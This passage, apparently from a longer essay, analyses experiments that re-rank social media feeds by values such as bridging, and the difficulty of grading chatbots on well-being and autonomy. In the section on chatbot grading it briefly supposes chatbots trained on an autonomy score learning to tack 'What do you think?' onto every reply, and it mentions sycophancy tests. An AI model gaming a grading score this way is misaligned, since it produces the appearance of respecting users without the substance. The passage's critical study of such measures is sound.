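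People also disagree about whether an informed adult's choice is final when only her own welfare is at stake. Imagine a user who understands that her feed makes her miserable and asks for more of it. If her choice is final, the platform should comply. A designer who optimises for welfare would hesitate. Someone who believes in ethical limits on design would probably honour the request as long as the feed did not trick her, and a contractualist would ask what rule users would have wanted beforehand for such cases.

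The last disagreement is about whether a fair procedure is enough to justify a policy. Suppose everyone who might apply for a benefit votes on the three policies and chooses A, knowing that it will wrong 20 of them but not which 20. If a fair vote is enough, the office may adopt A. If a standard must be one that nobody could reasonably reject, the office has to ask whether the 20 could reasonably object once they know who they are. A defender of rights would say the vote could never authorise false accusations.

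### A music feed and a benefits decision

A listener can easily skip a song or cancel the service, and she bears most of the effects of her choices, so following those choices is a sensible default for a music feed. Ranking songs by a single score does little harm, because she is happy to trade new songs against familiar ones. She might also like an optional mode that plays less of the singer who distracts her from work. Some limits still apply. For example, the service should not infer from her playlists that she is depressed and sell that information to advertisers. The size of λ hardly matters, though, because a dull recommendation wrongs nobody.

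A claimant cannot take her case to a rival benefits office, and she may lose her home if this one makes a mistake. It is also unclear what following the user's choices would mean, because the user is the official rather than the claimant. Welfare matters a great deal, since the office has to spend a limited budget where it helps most. But the office should pursue welfare within limits, such as not holding nationality against anyone and giving everyone it refuses reasons and a chance to reply. Within those limits, it still has to weigh one good against another, for instance when it decides how thorough each hearing should be. Claimants should have a say in this, because they know which mistakes are hardest to put right. Their say cannot replace the limits, because democratic decisions can also do serious harm, as when an elected Dutch parliament passed the law that ruined thousands of families.

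The same recommendation can be trivial for one person and serious for another. A listener may barely notice which songs a music service recommends, while a musician may depend on those recommendations for her rent. She did not choose how the service ranks songs, and may have nowhere else to find an audience. The service can let listeners' choices determine most of the ranking and still owe her an explanation if her songs suddenly vanish from it, and a way to correct the error if a filter has mistaken her for a fake account.

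## Tests of ranking and evaluation by human values

Researchers have recently turned values such as mutual respect into numbers and used those numbers to rank live social media feeds. Their experiments give some idea of what happens when feeds are ranked for something other than engagement.

### From a value to a number

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different rankings could make Americans less hostile to supporters of the other main party. Political scientists call this hostility affective polarisation.

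The researchers had to choose what the feed should favour, and two of their rankings favoured "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and respect. Their stated aim was to make conflict constructive rather than to eliminate it. Favouring these posts is still open to dispute, because someone who thinks that the other party threatens democracy may regard anger at it as justified, and researchers can't use a ranking formula to determine which anger is deserved.

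A program then has to recognise the chosen qualities. The researchers used classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that had trained a language model on people's ratings of nearly 12,000 online comments. One classifier, meant to detect nuance, did about as well as several others in a standard test. Given one nuanced comment and one that lacked nuance, it scored the nuanced one higher 88% of the time. The researchers later dropped it because they found that its scores mostly reflected a comment's length, so a feed that relied on it would have rewarded people for writing too much. They also dropped classifiers for profanity and flirtation, which flagged too many constructive comments.

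Next, someone has to set the weights. One ranking averaged six bridging qualities. Another subtracted half the average score for divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering and moral outrage, and half the average score for toxicity, such as insults and threats. The table applies both rankings to two invented posts. In one, a woman angrily describes how her father died after the local hospital closed. In the other, a man thanks his neighbours for a pleasant street party.

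| | Hospital post | Street party post |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging qualities | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Divisive rhetoric | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Toxicity | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Score without penalties | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Score with penalties | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The hospital post contains more reasoning and personal experience, so it ranks first without the penalties but falls below the street party post with them. Some people would welcome a calmer feed, and others would say it hides a grievance the town needs to hear about.

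Finally, researchers have to check whether the ranking achieved its purpose, using a measure that the ranking did not use. Participants rated each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and said how comfortable they would be having friends from each party. The researchers looked at the gap between the answers for the two parties, but such a gap can also close for a bad reason. If a man who rates his own side 80 and the other side 40 comes to dislike everybody and rates both sides 20, his gap falls from 40 to zero.

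### Five rankings on three platforms

The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, before and after the American presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the top posts on Facebook, X and Reddit and sent them to the researchers' server. The server reordered the posts, replaced some or added new ones before the user saw the feed. The control group's posts went through the same server unchanged, so everyone had the same delay.

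Outside teams had proposed three of the rankings in a competition judged by experts. The organisers, who had some funding from Jigsaw, chose the other two, which were based on Jigsaw's classifiers. The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people to get a final sample of 9,386, of whom about 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

The table shows how each ranking changed the results relative to the control group. Polarisation and reported experiences are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

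| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation | Reported experiences | Minutes a day on X | Minutes a day on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved bridging posts and comments up | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 | −0.30 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved toxic and divisive ones down | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* | −0.37* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* | −0.46* |
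| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* | +0.06 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 | −0.38* |

Polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five rankings. The gap in warmth between the parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, though this estimate alone falls just short of significance at the 5% level. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the change would undo two and a half years of growth. But the average gap was about 40 degrees, so the rankings closed less than 4% of it.

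The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, which they measured with five standard questions, such as how often people had felt cheerful or woken up rested. The estimated effect was −0.003 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.04 either way, so a large average effect is very unlikely. They also found no significant effect on empathy between the parties, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. Add News, which was meant to improve people's knowledge, didn't do so, but it reduced polarisation as much as any other ranking.

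An index of users' reported experiences worsened slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations. It combines answers about whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen content they considered bad for the world. Two interventions, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, account for most of the decline. Both inserted posts from accounts that users had not chosen to follow, and people may find news depressing or dislike having their assumptions contradicted.

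The result for time is the most surprising. The paper reports that, averaged across all five rankings, people spent an extra 0.32 minutes a day on X, 0.37 fewer on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit. If X's own ranking already kept people on the site for as long as possible, any change to it should have reduced their time there. However, the reported averages almost exactly match the paper's figures for the two bridging rankings alone, and the paper doesn't explain why. A simple average of the five separate estimates for X is an extra 0.13 minutes. The result is still surprising because two rankings each increased time on X significantly, although Diverse Approval reduced it by half a minute.

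### What pooling and desktop delivery imply

Pooling the five groups let the researchers detect an effect too small to show up reliably in most of the groups separately. The pooled result shows whether informed changes to a feed can reduce polarisation, but it is less useful to a company, which has to launch a particular ranking.

The researchers also registered ten main outcomes in advance. With that many tests, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time if the outcomes were unrelated. After a strict correction for this, the worsening of reported experiences would remain significant, but the fall in polarisation would not. The fall is more believable than this suggests, because all five estimates point the same way and an earlier experiment found something similar. Still, the evidence that these rankings annoyed people a little is at least as strong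 as the evidence that they reduced hostility.

The extension worked only on computers, where participants actively used the three platforms for an average of about eight and a half minutes a day. Just over half of them reported spending more than 90 minutes a day on social media altogether, and for most of that time they saw ordinary feeds. A platform that changed its ranking on phones too might therefore have a larger effect, but also larger side effects. Part of the extra time on X could have come from people switching from their phones to their computers, which the extension could not detect.

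Stray and colleagues expect further gains if a whole platform adopts such a ranking, because users who become less hostile would share less hostile posts and creators would adapt. Their experiment could not test this because it changed only the participants' own feeds.

### An earlier test on X and the 2020 experiments

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a narrower change. In the summer of 2024, the researchers recruited 1,256 X users for ten days and altered some of their feeds during the last seven. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post that expressed at least four.

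One experiment moved flagged posts far down the feed, so treated participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did. They ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party. In a parallel experiment, participants saw 23% more hostile political content than their control group and ended up 2.5 degrees colder. These opposite results are hard to explain unless the posts themselves affected people's feelings. The size of each effect is uncertain, with a plausible range from about 0.2 degrees to more than 4.

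While scrolling, participants also felt less angry and sad when they saw fewer of these posts, and angrier and sadder when they saw more. A survey the day after the experiment found no lasting difference in their emotions. Likes, reposts and time on X did not change significantly either, though a larger study might have found small changes.

Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site that they had removed no posts because they were wary of censorship concerns. Users could still reach every post by scrolling, but this answers only part of the concern, because a post loses most of its audience when hardly anyone scrolls far enough to see it.

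Stray and colleagues call their result similar to this one, but the two figures measure different things. The 2.1 degrees are added warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 degrees are a reduction in the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other. People cooled towards their own party about as much as they warmed to the other, and neither change was significant on its own. The experiments therefore agree that ranking can affect hostility, but their results are less similar than the two figures make them look.

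The 2020 election experiments with Meta found no effect on polarisation, and the best explanation is that they changed more than the amount of uncivil content people saw. According to the summary in *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French work on fake news, people whose Facebook and Instagram feeds became chronological saw less uncivil content but more political and unreliable content. These changes may have cancelled each other out. Piccardi and colleagues similarly argue that switching to chronological order is a diffuse change, and so more likely to give mixed results than moving hostile posts directly.

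The platform may also matter. When Stray and his co-authors excluded everyone who had used X in the two weeks before their rankings started, the estimated fall in polarisation was only 0.015 standard deviations and no longer statistically significant. Because that sample was much smaller, the result only weakly suggests that X's feed had more hostility to remove.

Timing could also be part of the explanation. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to chronological order and found that it reduced engagement on average but increased it in about a third of the months studied. The simulation modelled retweets and has no bearing on polarisation itself, but it is a reason not to expect results from autumn 2020 to predict those from autumn 2024. Small samples are a less likely explanation, since the Instagram experiment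 alone had more than 21,000 participants.

### Ranking by a user's declared values

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what the feed should favour. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues built a system that lets the user decide, which they tested in 2025 and described in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2026). The system uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with values that tend to conflict on opposite sides.

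The language model GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value. The user gives every value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranks posts by their weighted total. If a user sets caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5, a nurse's appeal for money to help a patient might score 5 for caring and 2 for wealth, for a total of 5 − 1 = 4. An investor's boast about his new yacht might score 0 for caring and 6 for wealth, for a total of −3.

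The researchers compared GPT-4o's scores with human ratings of 4,562 posts. The model was off by 0.95 points from the average human rating, while an individual rater was typically off by 1.07. The model was therefore about as accurate as an individual rater, although an error of nearly a full point is substantial on this scale.

In the first experiment, 141 American X users filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value that mattered to them, and had to say which contained more of that value. They were right 76% of the time. Accuracy was 90% for caring and 47% for not upsetting other people, though only 17 participants saw a feed ranked by the second value.

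In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They picked out their own feed 63% of the time overall, 73% if they had changed one slider and 62% if they had changed more. These figures overstate how often people recognised their feed, because someone who guesses will be right half the time. If participants guessed whenever they could not tell, they recognised the feed in about 52% of trials in the first experiment and only about 27% in the second.

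Recognising a feed is also a necessary but weak test. A user who can't see any effect of her settings has no real control, but she could recognise the feed and still find it dull. Each experiment lasted a single session, which is too short to show whether people would keep using such a feed or be better off with it. The slider settings correlated only moderately with people's questionnaire answers (0.39 on average). This isn't necessarily an error, since someone can value tradition highly without wanting to read about it in a feed.

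Users could also turn down every value they disagree with. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can push a value away from what other people see. They haven't tested this limit, and it would remove some of the control that makes the system attractive.

### Grading chatbots on well-being and autonomy

Stray and his co-authors could ask people how they were feeling months after their feeds changed, but tests of chatbots often assess only the replies. In a benchmark for well-being or respect for autonomy, people or another language model can grade those replies, as Cheng and colleagues did for sycophancy, but the designers have to decide what counts as good for the user.

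Philosophers disagree about what welfare is. Hedonists think it consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Others think it consists of getting what one wants, or of having certain goods, such as health and friendship, whether or not one wants them. These views can lead to different grades for a chatbot's replies to a man who asks about leaving his job with nothing else lined up. A cheerful reply that calms his nerves may get a high grade from a hedonist who considers only how he feels that night. A reply that helps him write a good resignation letter gives him what he asked for. One that asks about his savings and his marriage does best when graded against a list of goods. A single score for "well-being" doesn't show which of these views the grader applied.

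A score for autonomy has a similar problem. The grader may reward replies that set out the considerations and leave the decision to the user. That is usually right, but the grader could penalise a blunt warning that the man needs to hear. Chatbots trained on the score could also learn to end every reply with "What do you think?", which is easy to add and may not affect how he decides.

The larger problem is working out how a system's score relates to its effects on people's lives. The sycophancy tests by OpenAI and by Cheng and colleagues measured chatbots' replies or, at most, people's intentions right after a conversation.

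For a convincing check, researchers could randomly assign people to two versions of the same chatbot, one that scores high on the benchmark and one that scores low, and survey them some months later. If the people using the high-scoring version were no better off, the benchmark would be measuring a style of writing. Until a benchmark has passed a test like this, a company's advertised score is evidence about its chatbot's answers but provides very little evidence about how its users fare.

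### Whether the new measure becomes another bad proxy

Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric began as a measure of what users valued, but the company ended up protecting the score itself. The same could happen to a measure of bridging or caring, because Goodhart's law also applies to well-meant targets.

The recent experiments did little to test how well their measures hold up when people or systems try to maximise them. Stray and his co-authors did not train a system to maximise the bridging score, and the people who wrote the posts did not know the score existed. If X used it for everyone, creators would learn what raises it. Some might write more thoughtfully, but others might add a sentence of sympathy to an attack or invent a personal story, since the formula gives personal stories as much weight as reasoning. Similarly, a post that expresses caring can be an appeal for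 a sick child who doesn't exist.

Of the safeguards that have been tested, the most useful was surveying people about outcomes that the rankings did not use. The surveys revealed that Add News and Challenging Stereotypes made people's experiences slightly worse, which no bridging score would have shown. It also helps to have people inspect a classifier's results, as the problem with the nuance classifier shows. Challenging Stereotypes labelled posts by hand to set limits on outrage-bait and conspiracy theories, since a post can defy a stereotype and still be of poor quality.

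Nobody systematically compared the Diverse Approval ranking's predictions of what Republicans and Democrats would value with the opinions of real Republicans and Democrats. These systems also need maintenance. When the program that labelled new posts for Challenging Stereotypes failed for about two weeks in January 2025, users received posts that should already have expired.

A platform could reduce the danger by keeping its surveys out of the formula and repeating them after every large change, with a control group. If the bridging score kept rising while people's answers stopped improving, the score would no longer be a good guide. This could plausibly work, but a six-month experiment with fixed rules can't show how well it would hold up against years of attempts to game the formula. The company would also have to be willing to give up a higher score when the survey results no longer supported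 it.

### Autonomy, dignity and the people who post

None of the ten main outcomes in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge measured autonomy or dignity. A survey could assess autonomy by asking people whether they would approve of the new ranking once it was explained to them. This matters because these rankings can affect people without their noticing. In the experiment by Piccardi et al., 74% of participants said that the extension had not affected their experience of X. That helps the research, since people who don't know what has changed can't easily give the answers they think the researchers want. But it also means that the feed changed how some participants felt about their fellow citizens without their knowledge. They had at least agreed to take part in a study. A platform's ordinary users would not have, and some would call such a change manipulation even if they liked the result.

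Jahanbakhsh and her co-authors came closer to testing autonomy, because their users set the weights. They measured whether people recognised the result and how much effort the sliders took, but not whether people felt more in control of what they read or still agreed with their settings a month later.

Dignity is harder to measure. A benefits office could ask claimants whether its staff had treated them with respect. Their answers would reveal some humiliations, but not the insult in the file of the man with dementia, because he never reads it. The office could instead count how many people it refused without giving specific reasons, and how long it took to correct mistakes. These figures would be useful, but an office under pressure could send everyone the same paragraph and report that it had given reasons in every case, so someone would still have to read a sample of the letters.

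The recent feed experiments also surveyed only adults in the United States, so they provide little evidence about teenagers or about countries with more than two large parties. They surveyed people only as readers. The woman who wrote about her father's death also has an interest in the ranking if it keeps her neighbours from ever seeing the post, but nobody asked people in her position about it.
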